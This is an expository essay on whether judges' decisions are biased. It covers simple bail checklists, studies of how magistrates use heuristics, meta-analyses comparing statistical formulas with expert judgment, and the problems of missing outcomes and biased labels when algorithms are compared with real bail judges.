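In some environments, a simple rule has no extra bias. In *Ecological rationality and economics*, Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023) describe rules that compare two options on the most important fact and move on to the next fact only if there is a tie. Such a rule always agrees with a weighted sum if each fact outweighs all the less important ones put together. For example, suppose a missed court date counts for 4 points, a pending charge for 2 and unemployment for 1. If only one of two defendants has missed a court date, that defendant scores higher, because the other can have at most 3 points. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the rule would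 sometimes get the order wrong.

Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, who favor the ecological program, report that this condition and two similar ones are very common in 51 real datasets. In the median dataset, at least one of the three conditions held closely enough for the shortcut to match linear regression in about 90% of cases.

### How short a bail checklist can be

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, tested how much accuracy is lost by using a very short checklist. They studied 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large American city, in which judges had decided whether to release defendants before trial or set bail. The checklist uses only age and missed court dates. Defendants under 21 get 8 points, falling in steps to 0 at age 51. One missed court date adds 6 points, two add 8, three add 9, and four or more add 10. A 19-year-old who has missed one court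 date scores 14, and a 45-year-old who has missed two scores 10.

To make the checklist, the team fitted a logistic regression with these two facts, rescaled the weights and rounded them to whole numbers. The checklist performed almost identically to a random forest that used 64 facts. If judges had released everyone with fewer than 10.5 points, they would have released an estimated 84% of defendants instead of 69%, while the share who missed court would have risen only from 13.3% to 13.6%.

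These figures are partly guesswork, because nobody saw how defendants who had bail set would have behaved if released without it. Jung and colleagues tested how much their estimates would change if judges had noticed something not in the data that doubled or halved a defendant's odds of missing court. The estimates typically moved by about half a percentage point.

Two facts may not be enough for every decision. Jung and colleagues also tried their method on 22 other datasets, on subjects from credit to breast lumps. Checklists of at most five facts ranked a random case with the outcome above a random case without it 87% of the time, compared with 92% for random forests that used all the facts. The checklists therefore misranked 13 pairs in 100 instead of 8, which could matter a great deal if the outcome is cancer.

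They also give a formula for the loss, which assumes that the full model's scores follow a bell curve for each outcome:

simple rule's accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(full model's accuracy) / √(1 + γ))

Accuracy here means the share of pairs ranked correctly, and Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below x. γ is the variance of the noise that simplifying adds, divided by the variance of the full model's scores among cases with the same outcome. If the full model ranks 90% of pairs correctly, the simple rule ranks about 85% correctly when γ is 0.5 and about 82% when γ is 1. So simplifying lowers accuracy only modestly as long as it adds less variance than the scores already had among cases with the same outcome.

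The checklist's success in bail decisions is good evidence that a shortcut can work, but not that judges use a good one. The judges knew the defendants' ages and records too, yet they released young defendants with four or more missed court dates about half the time, roughly as often as older defendants who had missed only one.

### The shortcuts judges take

English magistrates, most of whom are unpaid volunteers, also seem to decide bail with very few facts. *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001) compared two weighted sums with the "matching heuristic" as models of their decisions in hypothetical and real cases. The heuristic checks a few facts in order and stops at the first one that counts against the defendant. If none does, it predicts release without conditions. It described and predicted the decisions better than either weighted sum, and a single fact usually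 determined the outcome. In an article published that year, Dhami and Peter Ayton reported the same result for most of the magistrates.

That doesn't quite prove that magistrates think this way. If the facts in a file tend to favour the same decision, a one-fact rule and a weighted sum will make nearly the same predictions. Dhami found few such correlations in her cases, which supports her argument. But *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* (2008) didn't reproduce the heuristic's advantage. In that study, the heuristic fitted nearly as well as a weighted model, which is still impressive for a rule that uses only a fraction of the facts.

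*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 Houston magistrates and modeled each magistrate with a small decision tree of at most five questions about a case. The team first removed the roughly 18% of cases that none of their good models could predict. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. If we count the removed cases as failures, 85% drops to about 70% for a magistrate with an average share of them.

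The removed cases may also be the most interesting ones. Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 of them and found clerical errors, charges in other counties, and details missing from the data, such as how violent an assault had been. They treat all of these as noise. But a magistrate who looks at how badly someone was hurt is using judgment, so leaving these cases out makes magistrates look more mechanical than they are.

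Even in the cases that remained, the magistrates followed different rules. The decision trees for two of them disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. When the team matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Age helped predict every magistrate's decisions, and for 12 of the 21, whether the defendant was black was among the 15 most useful predictors. Race might partly stand in for something missing from the records, but its predictive value is a reason to look at those 12 magistrates more closely. A simple rule may be as good as a complicated one, but these rules can't all be good if they give opposite answers for the same young defendants.

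Which facts magistrates rely on matters as much as how many they use. Dhami (2003) observed hearings in London and found that a rule with three questions predicted one court's decisions well. The questions were whether the prosecution had opposed bail or asked for conditions, whether an earlier court had imposed conditions or custody, and whether the police had done so. If the answer to any of them was yes, the magistrates usually did something similar, which Dhami described as passing the buck.

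Following the prosecutor can be efficient when the prosecutor has read the whole file and asks for custody only with good reason, because the request then gives the court a useful summary. But magistrates must by law make their own decision, and one who always agrees with the prosecutor adds no independent judgment. Agreement among the prosecutor, the earlier court and the police may also be weak evidence that they are right, because the prosecutor may have followed the earlier court, which may have followed the police.

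One way to test whether a magistrate's habit of following the prosecutor is a bias is to change the facts of a case and keep the prosecutor's request the same. If the decision never changes, the prosecutor is effectively making it. Dhami's thesis suggests that the facts may matter little, because schemes that gave courts extra information for bail decisions had no effect on what magistrates decided, but made them more confident afterwards. An AI system trained on decisions like these would probably learn to agree with the prosecutor too.

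### Replies to Gigerenzer

In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), Kahneman and Tversky replied to Gigerenzer's earlier papers. They argued that he had misrepresented their position and cited evidence that people make large, systematic errors about frequencies as well as about the probabilities of single events. This is compatible with the mammogram results, because the gynecologists had all the numbers they needed and only had to combine them, while a judge estimating how often defendants like this one flee has to come up with the numbers herself.

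Keith Stanovich and Richard West suggested a way to decide which side is right about a particular task. In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), they compared students' answers to many of the classic problems with their scores on tests of cognitive ability. If the textbook answer to a problem is the wrong standard, there is no obvious reason why students with higher scores should prefer it. On several problems they did prefer it, which suggests that the other students were making mistakes. On some others they did not, which Stanovich and West took as a sign that the standard might be wrong or that students had understood the question differently.

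This approach seems sensible, though able students may also be better at guessing which answer the examiner wants. Gigerenzer mentions that experienced intelligence officers were more affected by wording than college students were, which fits his own view.

Sanjit Dhami (an economist, not the psychologist who studied magistrates), Ali al-Nowaihi and Cass Sunstein criticize the ecological program in *Heuristics and Public Policy* (2019). They accept that people rely on heuristics, which are often useful, but argue that critics who use this to attack "nudges", policies that steer people's choices without restricting them, have seriously misunderstood the research. They are surely right on the general point, because a shortcut can work well on average and still fail predictably in certain cases. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, who take the other side, admit that Tversky and Kahneman's original 1974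 article didn't make the sweeping claims about human irrationality that later authors did.

### Three questions about an alleged bias

The dispute suggests three questions to ask before counting something as a bias in judges. Which norm does it break? Does that norm fit the task? Does breaking it leave anyone worse off? The table applies these questions to five examples.

| What the judge does | Norm broken | Does the norm fit? | Who bears the cost? |
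|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a longer sentence after a high roll of the dice | Similar cases deserve similar sentences | Yes, because dice say nothing about the case | The defendant |
| Denies asylum more readily after a run of grants | Each application depends on its own facts | Yes, if the cases are unrelated | The next applicant |
| Trusts a defendant more because of a probation officer's wording | The same facts deserve the same decision | Often not, because wording can reveal the officer's opinion | Perhaps nobody, if the officer is right |
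| Decides bail on a single fact | A judge should weigh every relevant fact | Not always for accuracy, but yes if the law requires it | Defendants whose other facts would have changed the result |
| Lets inadmissible evidence affect the verdict | Excluded evidence must not count | Yes, by law | The side that the rule protects |

The question of whether a shortcut does harm needs more care in court than in Gigerenzer's examples. He cites a review by Arkes and colleagues (2016), who looked for evidence that people with alleged biases end up poorer, sicker or less happy, and found little or no such evidence. For example, none of the more than 100 studies of people with inconsistent preferences showed that anyone could repeatedly exploit them for money. Gigerenzer acknowledges that a lack of evidence for harm doesn't show that there is none. More importantly, these are mostly harms to the person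 who makes the mistake. When a judge sentences badly, the harm falls on defendants and victims, so we would have to look for it there.

The ecological critique doesn't excuse a judge who is influenced by a fact that the law excludes. Gigerenzer defends mental shortcuts by showing that psychologists chose the wrong standard, such as a rule of probability that doesn't apply to short sequences. But when a statute bars a complainant's sexual history from affecting the verdict, the statute is the standard. The Arizona judges who convicted less often after ruling such evidence inadmissible violated that standard, even if their reasoning was natural.

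A judge who relied on evidence the law excludes couldn't defend doing so by arguing that the evidence was informative. Drugs that the police found in an illegal search are often excellent evidence of guilt, but courts may have to exclude them anyway, because the rule exists to control the police, not to make verdicts more accurate. Jung and colleagues left race out of their bail rules because of legal and policy concerns. They report that including it made no significant difference to performance, but the legal objection would be the same if it had.

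## Comparing the accuracy of formulas and people

A direct way to test whether a machine would judge better than a person is to have both predict the outcomes of the same cases and see which is right more often. We can't determine this from a list of biases, because some of the habits that psychologists call biases do no harm. Psychologists have been comparing predictions in this way since the 1920s. They call prediction by a fixed formula or table "actuarial" or "mechanical", and prediction by a person "clinical", even when the person is a parole officer or a dean.

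### Early contests

In 1928, the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call it the earliest comparison they know of. Burgess listed 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offenses, and counted how many were favorable for each prisoner. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

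Sarbin (1943) gave people a bigger information advantage over the formula. College counselors read each freshman's test scores, personality inventory and eight-page form, interviewed the student, and then predicted the student's grades. The formula used only an aptitude score and high school grades, but it did about as well as the counselors for women and significantly better for men.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the people in all but one, and correcting a statistical error made that one a tie.

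The formulas that outperformed people were simple, and some relied on subjective impressions. Wittman (1941) made a scale to predict how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of its 30 items were psychiatrists' opinions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale put about 81% of the patients in the correct one of five outcome categories, while the hospital's psychiatrists managed about 45%. The psychiatrists' impressions were evidently useful, but the psychiatrists were bad at combining them.

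### Grove's 136 studies

The best-known comparison is a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) that William Grove and four colleagues published in 2000, and that Grove and Meehl had summarized earlier. The team found 136 studies in which people and a formula both predicted something about the health or behavior of the same individuals. Topics included medical diagnosis, bankruptcy, parole violations and violence. The people always had at least as much information as the formula, and in most studies they had more. The team left out some comparisons in which the people could decline to predict difficult cases and the formula could not.

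Some studies reported the share of correct predictions and others reported correlations, so the team converted both to a common scale. For shares, the difference is:

effect = arcsin √(formula's share correct) − arcsin √(people's share correct)

This conversion weights improvements near 100% more heavily, because they are harder to achieve. Going from 50% to 60% correct counts as 0.1, and so does going from 90% to about 95%. Grove and colleagues represented each study by its median difference and counted 0.1 or more as a clear win, a cutoff that Grove and Meehl admit is somewhat arbitrary.

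The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, people were clearly more accurate in eight, and the two were about equal in 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The eight studies that favored people had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attribute those results to chance and to the extra information that people often had. Training and experience made little or no difference. People did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview data, which is some evidence against the view that a judge learns a lot from seeing a defendant in person.

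Nearly half of the studies found no meaningful difference between formulas and experts, so it is about right to say that formulas rarely do worse than experts, but too strong to say that they do better. Grove and Meehl would also count these ties in the formula's favor because it usually costs less. That makes sense for a hospital on a budget, but a lower cost doesn't make a prediction less biased.

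### Hiring, admissions and crime

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compares the accuracy of formulas and people in making predictions for employers and universities. It combines 25 samples, matching the information available to the formulas and the people as closely as possible. The table shows the average correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

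| Outcome | Formula | People |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results of job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formula's correlation is more than 50% higher than the experts', but both are modest. The formula's predictions account for about 19% of the variation in job performance, and the experts' for about 8% (the square of each correlation). The formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes when Kuncel and colleagues made the strictest allowance for formulas fitting their original data too closely.

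Formulas seem to have a larger advantage over people when predicting crime. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found that formulas were 13% more accurate across 67 studies, and 17% more accurate for violent or criminal behavior, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, an article for forensic psychologists.

Much of the older research on predicting crime was poor. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021) examined the 46 studies of unaided judgment behind nine earlier reviews. Two-thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many didn't ask anyone for a prediction and instead treated a decision to release a prisoner as a prediction that the prisoner was safe, though a parole board can have other reasons for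 releasing someone.

Several of the same researchers later did a better review, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025). They registered their plan in advance and used only studies that compared a tool directly with unaided judgment. They found 31, with 169 effect sizes and 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools were significantly better at predicting violent, sexual and general offending, even after the team allowed for flaws in the studies and for differences in population and setting. This settles fairly well that the tools are more accurate, but a significant difference can still be small. The law professor Sonja Starr had objected in 2014 that the average advantage of formulas "is not drastic".

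A tool can also beat people without being very accurate. Researchers often rate risk tools by the share of pairs they rank correctly, as in the tests of short checklists. This measure is called the area under the curve (AUC), and guessing scores 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Even at 0.73, a tool ranks more than a quarter of pairs in the wrong order. Fazel and colleagues (2012) found that tools for predicting violence had an average positive predictive value of 41%, so most people flagged as high risk did not commit a violent offense.

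Even these figures may be too high. Palo Alto University cites a finding by Singh and colleagues (2013) that studies by a tool's designers report about twice the predictive validity that independent studies do, so a court considering a tool should check who tested it.

Structured professional judgment falls between a formula and unaided judgment. An evaluator rates a fixed list of risk factors, then decides on the overall risk without adding up points. This method seems to predict violence about as well as actuarial tools do. If so, formulas are accurate partly because they direct attention to the right facts, and a checklist could do the same for a judge. This explanation doesn't fit easily with the view of Kuncel and colleagues that people gather information well and go wrong mainly when they combine it.

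### Where people keep up

Doctors do better against formulas than most experts do. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covered 31 studies that compared doctors with diagnostic rules for conditions such as blood clots, broken ankles and appendicitis. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors and the rule missed diagnoses at similar rates. No rule both missed a smaller share of diagnoses and cleared more patients than the doctors did.

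Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences between rules and doctors came from the cutoffs used. In one study of 8,138 patients with a suspected blood clot in the lungs, a rule called PERC caught 96% of the clots and doctors caught 71%. But the rule cleared only 24% of the patients, while the doctors cleared 67%. Doctors could have missed fewer clots by sending more people for scans.

In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors collected information in a structured way before giving their opinion, which could include the facts the rule used. This may have helped them as a checklist helps a forensic psychologist. Unlike parole boards, doctors also often find out within days whether a diagnosis was right.

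Pontén, Flygare and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, also found no significant difference in accuracy. They asked clinicians in Sweden to predict which teenagers would stop injuring themselves after an online therapy. The clinicians were right 63% of the time, and a random forest with the same information was right 67% of the time. Adding the clinicians' predictions to the model didn't improve it.

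The clinicians and the model had almost the same overall accuracy, but their errors went in different directions. The clinicians predicted that 61% of the patients would stop, and the model's error rates imply that it predicted about 44%. About half of the patients whose outcome is known did stop, so the clinicians were too optimistic and the model was, if anything, slightly too pessimistic.

Some outcomes are hard for any method to predict. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies and found that the algorithms were no better than older risk scales. Only 6% to 17% of the people they flagged went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. That share is low mainly because these outcomes are rare. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 will harm themselves, and an algorithm catches six of them and wrongly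 flags 7% of the other 990. It will flag about 75 people, 69 of whom will not harm themselves. The review didn't test clinicians' predictions, which may be no better.

### Why formulas usually win

A person who combines facts can give them the wrong weights, or can weight them differently from one case to the next. Kuncel and colleagues separate these errors with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised. If the person knows nothing useful beyond the recorded facts, then:

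person's accuracy = predictability × match × consistency

Each term is a correlation. Predictability is how well the best weighted sum of the facts predicts the outcome. To get the other two terms, we fit another weighted sum to the person's past predictions, which gives the average weight the person puts on each fact. Match is how closely this fitted sum agrees with the best one, and consistency is how closely the person's actual predictions follow the fitted sum.

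Suppose these are 0.60, 0.90 and 0.80 for a parole officer. Her accuracy is 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.43. If we replace her with the formula fitted to her predictions, consistency rises to 1 and accuracy to 0.54, even though the formula uses no information that she didn't have.

Lewis Goldberg found this effect in 1970 with psychologists who used personality tests to judge whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. Models of the psychologists generally predicted more accurately than the psychologists did. Kuncel and colleagues report that later research has repeatedly found the same. It may be true of judges too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that when Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model to imitate bail judges, the model did better at reducing crime than the judges did.

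The officer might make up for her inconsistency if she noticed things that the recorded facts leave out. The full equation adds a term for this:

C × √(1 − predictability²) × √(1 − consistency²)

C is the correlation between the part of her predictions that the facts can't explain and the part of the outcomes that the facts can't explain. With the numbers above, the term is 0.48 × C, so C would have to be about 0.23 for her to be as accurate as her own model. Kuncel and colleagues report that C is typically zero or very small.

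The model keeps the officer's biases, though. If she gives too much weight to a prisoner's neighborhood, the model will do the same in every case.

The exact weights in a formula matter surprisingly little. In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that formulas often predict better than experts even when their weights aren't the ones that best fit the data. He called such formulas "improper". The simplest kind puts all the facts on a common scale and weights them equally, much as Burgess did with his 21 facts.

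We can see why with two unrelated facts whose correct weights are 2 and 1. If a formula weights them equally, its predictions have a correlation of 3/√10, or about 0.95, with those of the correct formula. If the correct formula's predictions have a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, the equal-weight formula's still have a correlation of 0.47. Getting the direction of a fact wrong is much worse. With weights of 2 and −1, the correlation with the outcome falls to 0.30.

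In Grove's data, formulas with properly estimated weights still did best, and simple unweighted sums did less well. Equal weights are most useful when there are few cases to learn from, or when a formula has to work somewhere new. Grove and Meehl note that if the best weights differ a lot between two populations, equal weights usually predict better in the second population than weights estimated from the first.

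### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are so rare.

People see broken legs too often. Overruling a yes-or-no prediction means reversing it, so it helps only if the formula would have been wrong in more than half of the overruled cases. Suppose a formula is right in 70% of ordinary cases and a judge overrules it 100 times. In 20 of these cases there really is a broken leg, and the formula is wrong. In the other 80, the formula would have been right 56 times and wrong 24 times. The judge therefore corrects 44 errors and makes 56 new ones. To do more good than harm, the judge would need a real broken leg in at least 29 of the 100 cases.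 If the formula were right in 90% of ordinary cases, the minimum would be 45.

A broken leg is a good reason to overrule a formula because it's easy to verify and almost settles the question, whereas a defendant's refusal to make eye contact is neither easy to verify nor close to decisive. Some judges do seem to overrule algorithms for good reasons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues (2025) in which a minority of bail judges did better than the algorithm that advised them, apparently because they made good use of details it didn't have.

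A more sweeping objection is that statistics describe groups, while a judge decides about one person. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette and can choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five. He will play only once, but he would be foolish to ignore the odds. They accept that a real problem remains because everyone belongs to many groups. A defendant may be 20 years old, employed and a first offender, and the reoffending rate depends on which of these facts we use to define his group.

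### Laypeople against COMPAS

An experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) seemed to show that risk tools have no advantage even over amateurs. People recruited online read descriptions of real defendants and predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, the commercial risk score at the center of a dispute about racial fairness.

But the participants learned whether each of their 50 predictions was right before they made the next one. Feedback can teach people how common reoffending is and which facts predict it. In a new experiment by Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020), risk tools significantly outperformed people who got no feedback, as Viljoen and colleagues report. Testing people without feedback is closer to courtroom conditions, because judges rarely learn so quickly whether they were right.

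The task may still have been too easy, because people in these experiments see a few relevant facts in the same format every time. A judge also gets police reports and victims' statements, and sees how the defendant behaves in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi regard this as a serious limitation, and the research on inadmissible evidence and sympathy suggests they are right. Even so, the original tie suggests that COMPAS, a commercial product, isn't very accurate, since untrained people matched it after a little practice.

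### Accuracy and bias

Almost all of these studies measure total accuracy, which depends on both bias and noise. Much of the formulas' advantage seems to come from less noise, since even a formula that models the expert's own judgments, or one that weights every factor equally, can beat the expert.

Correlation and AUC, the usual measures of accuracy, can't detect some biases. If an expert overestimates every defendant's risk by 20 percentage points, neither the correlation between predictions and outcomes nor the AUC changes. An expert and a formula could tie on both measures even though one of them greatly overestimates risk.

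A formula can also be more accurate than a judge overall but less accurate for one group. Suppose a judge predicts correctly for 325 of 500 defendants in each of two ethnic groups, and a formula does so for 400 in the first group and 300 in the second. The formula makes more correct predictions in total, 700 compared with 650, but fewer than the judge for the second group. None of the averages from Grove, Kuncel or Viljoen would show this difference.

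Without data on outcomes, we can't tell which side is biased. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (2025), a small pilot study, the AI models emphasized offenders' histories and often recommended more intensive management, while the human experts paid more attention to recent improvement. The AI models may have been too severe or the experts too trusting, and only the offenders' later behavior could help settle which.

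No later outcome shows whether an arbitration award was correct, so the research on formulas and experts gives little reason to expect a language model to decide contract disputes more correctly than an arbitrator. Bail decisions are easier to check because researchers can see whether released defendants return to court, though they can't observe what jailed defendants would have done.

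## Comparing with real judges when outcomes are missing or mismeasured

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. Anyone who compares an algorithm with judges therefore has to guess some of the outcomes. The comparison also assumes that the judges were trying to prevent the same thing the algorithm predicts, and that the records show what defendants did. If the guesses or assumptions are wrong, the algorithm can look better or worse than it is.

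### What jailed defendants would have done

Computer scientists call this problem of missing outcomes "selective labels." A label is the recorded outcome a model learns from, and these labels are selective because the judge's decision determines which cases have one. *The Selective Labels Problem* explains that the defendants whose outcomes we know are not a random sample of all defendants.

Suppose an algorithm would release 100 people whom judges jailed. Released defendants with similar records failed to appear in court 20% of the time, so a researcher forecasts that 20 of the 100 would fail to appear. But the judges had noticed something that isn't in the records (perhaps some of the 100 had no fixed address), and 40 would actually fail to appear.

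A mistake of this size can reverse the result. Suppose the algorithm would also jail 100 people whom the judges released, 30 of whom failed to appear. The swap would appear to reduce failures from 30 to 20 but would actually increase them to 40.

Jongbin Jung, Ravi Shroff, Avi Feller and Sharad Goel say that researchers commonly assume no unrecorded factors matter, and warn that if some do, an algorithm's real effects may differ from the predicted ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give an example from Virginia, where Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed a sentencing tool. The simulation assumed that prisoners, if released, would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. This could be right if, for example, judges jail people for seeming nervous and nervousness doesn't predict reoffending. But we can't tell from data on released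 people alone whether the signs judges respond to predict reoffending.

A court finds out when a released defendant fails to return, but it never finds out whether a jailed defendant would have returned. Evidence that judges release too many high-risk people is therefore usually stronger than evidence that they jail too many low-risk ones.

Missing outcomes can also make the algorithm itself less accurate. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that jailed defendants do appear in court, but only because they are in jail. Suppose judges jail 80 of 100 defendants of a certain type, and 8 of the 20 they release fail to appear, a failure rate of 40%. If a developer counts the other 80 as successful appearances, the rate drops to 8%, and the algorithm will treat the defendants judges worry about most as some of the safest.

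Selective labels were a problem even in a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains that researchers couldn't observe how defendants who had to post cash bail would have behaved if the judge had accepted a signature bond instead.

### Aims that the algorithm leaves out

An algorithm usually predicts one outcome, but a judge may care about several. Suppose a defendant charged with shoplifting has a 30% chance of missing court, and a defendant charged with a serious assault has a 15% chance. Jailing only the second defendant makes sense if the judge thinks his missing court would be four times as bad, because she is then comparing 30 × 1 with 15 × 4. She seems to have ranked the defendants backwards if we look only at their chances of missing court.

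Whether she is biased depends on the law. If the law lets her consider how serious the charge is, the algorithm leaves out part of her job. If the law tells her to consider only the chance of a missed court date, she is departing from the legal standard, even if her predictions are perfect. A better forecast wouldn't change her decision in either case, because she isn't wrong about the risk.

Economists call this the omitted payoff problem. It is worse in sentencing, where judges also consider deserved punishment and deterrence, than in bail, where their task is narrower. But researchers don't fully agree on what that task is. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes New York judges as predicting whether defendants will fail to appear. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022)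 also counts arrests for new crimes. A judge who jails someone certain to come to court but likely to be rearrested is making a mistake if only appearance matters, but may be right if new arrests count too.

### What arrest records miss

Studies of reoffending mostly measure arrests or convictions, because nobody has a record of every crime. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the records will be wrong by different amounts for the two groups, which is called label bias. Here is an invented example with two groups that reoffend equally often.

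| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 300 | 300 |
| Share of reoffenders whom police catch | 60% | 40% |
| Recorded reoffenders | 180 | 120 |
| Recorded rate | 18% | 12% |

A model calibrated to these records will score the first group 50% higher than the second, although the true rate is 30% in both. If it knows nothing else about these people and a court sets the cutoff for high risk at 15%, it will flag everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. The model will still pass a validation study that uses the same records, because its scores match the recorded rearrest rates of 18% and 12%.

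Some developers use convictions instead. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* defends this choice because a conviction requires much stronger evidence than an arrest, so people the police wrongly arrested don't count as reoffenders. The study acknowledges that convictions miss undetected crimes, which are the whole problem in the example. If half of the arrests in each group led to a conviction, the recorded rates would be 9% and 6%, and the first group would still score 50% higher.

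Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recommend putting more trust in studies of outcomes that don't depend on police resources, such as failure to appear. A court can record who missed a hearing no matter how many officers patrol the defendant's neighborhood. This is one reason bail is a better test of judges than sentencing or parole, where studies usually measure new arrests or convictions.

### Letting an algorithm take over from lenient judges

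*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison with working judges. The researchers trained a model on New York City bail cases to predict what defendants would do if released. The model is a series of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers had to compare its choices with the judges' without outcomes for the defendants who were jailed.

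New York assigns bail cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. The lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, so researchers can observe those people's outcomes.

In an example with invented numbers, two judges each get 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, and 135 of them fail to appear. The strict judge releases 800, and 112 fail to appear. Suppose the algorithm then jails the 100 people with the highest predicted risk among the 900 the lenient judge released. We know whether these 100 appeared because they actually went free, so we don't have to guess any outcomes. If 45 of them failed to appear, the algorithm leaves 800 people free with 90 failures, compared with the strict judge's 112. Both approaches jail 200 of 1,000 defendants.

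This method only tests what happens when an algorithm jails more people than the lenient judge did, so it can't test the release of anyone she jailed. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to simulate outcomes under several assumptions about how much the judges' unrecorded information mattered.

In these simulations, the algorithm could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, but not both at once. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court.

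The larger figure depends more on the missing outcomes. New York judges released about 73% of defendants in this period, jailing about 270 of every 1,000. Jailing 41.9% fewer would leave about 157 in jail, so at least 113 people whom the judges jailed would be released. If the algorithm predicts that 20% of them will fail and 40% actually do, as in the earlier example, there will be at least 23 more failures per 1,000 defendants than the simulation predicts. The policy would still jail far fewer people, but failures would increase.

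Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as defendants with a predicted risk of 48%. They also report that stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than the next-riskiest people.

Judges also seemed to give the current charge too much weight. They often released high-risk defendants charged with something minor and treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. This could be a prediction error, or the judges may think a serious charge raises the stakes. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that their algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime. That makes the second explanation less convincing, because a judge who cares most about violence should still prefer a rule that leads to less of it.

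In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) reanalyzed the same data with weaker assumptions. In the 2022 draft, he argues that the earlier comparison requires that all judges have the same aims and the same kind of private information, and that those aims not vary with the defendant's characteristics. Private information matters in the example with two judges. If the lenient judge is unusually good at reading people, the 100 defendants she jailed may have been the most dangerous. The algorithm keeps those 100 decisions, so some of its advantage over the strict judge would come from her skill.

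### Mistakes that hidden information can't excuse

Rambachan looks for decisions that no private information could justify. Suppose a judge estimates each defendant's chance of missing court from everything she knows, including what she sees in the courtroom, and jails everyone above 40%. If her predictions are accurate, then in any group, the people she releases will miss court at most 40% of the time on average, and the people she jails would have missed it more than 40% of the time. So no group she releases should miss court more often than any group she jails would have.

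Nobody knows how often jailed defendants would have failed to appear in court, but randomly assigning cases to judges makes it possible to set limits on that rate. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge are each randomly assigned 100 defendants with clean records. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 fail to appear. All or none of the other 10 might have failed, so between 18 and 28 of the 100 would fail if everyone were released. The strict judge releases 60, and nine fail. Random assignment makes the two groups similar, so about 18 to 28 of her defendants would also fail if all were released. The 40 she jailed would therefore include about nine to 19 failures, or roughly 23% to 48%.

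Suppose the strict judge also releases people with several missed court dates, and 55% of them fail. The defendants with clean records whom she jailed would have failed at most 48% of the time, whatever she had noticed about them, so she has ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

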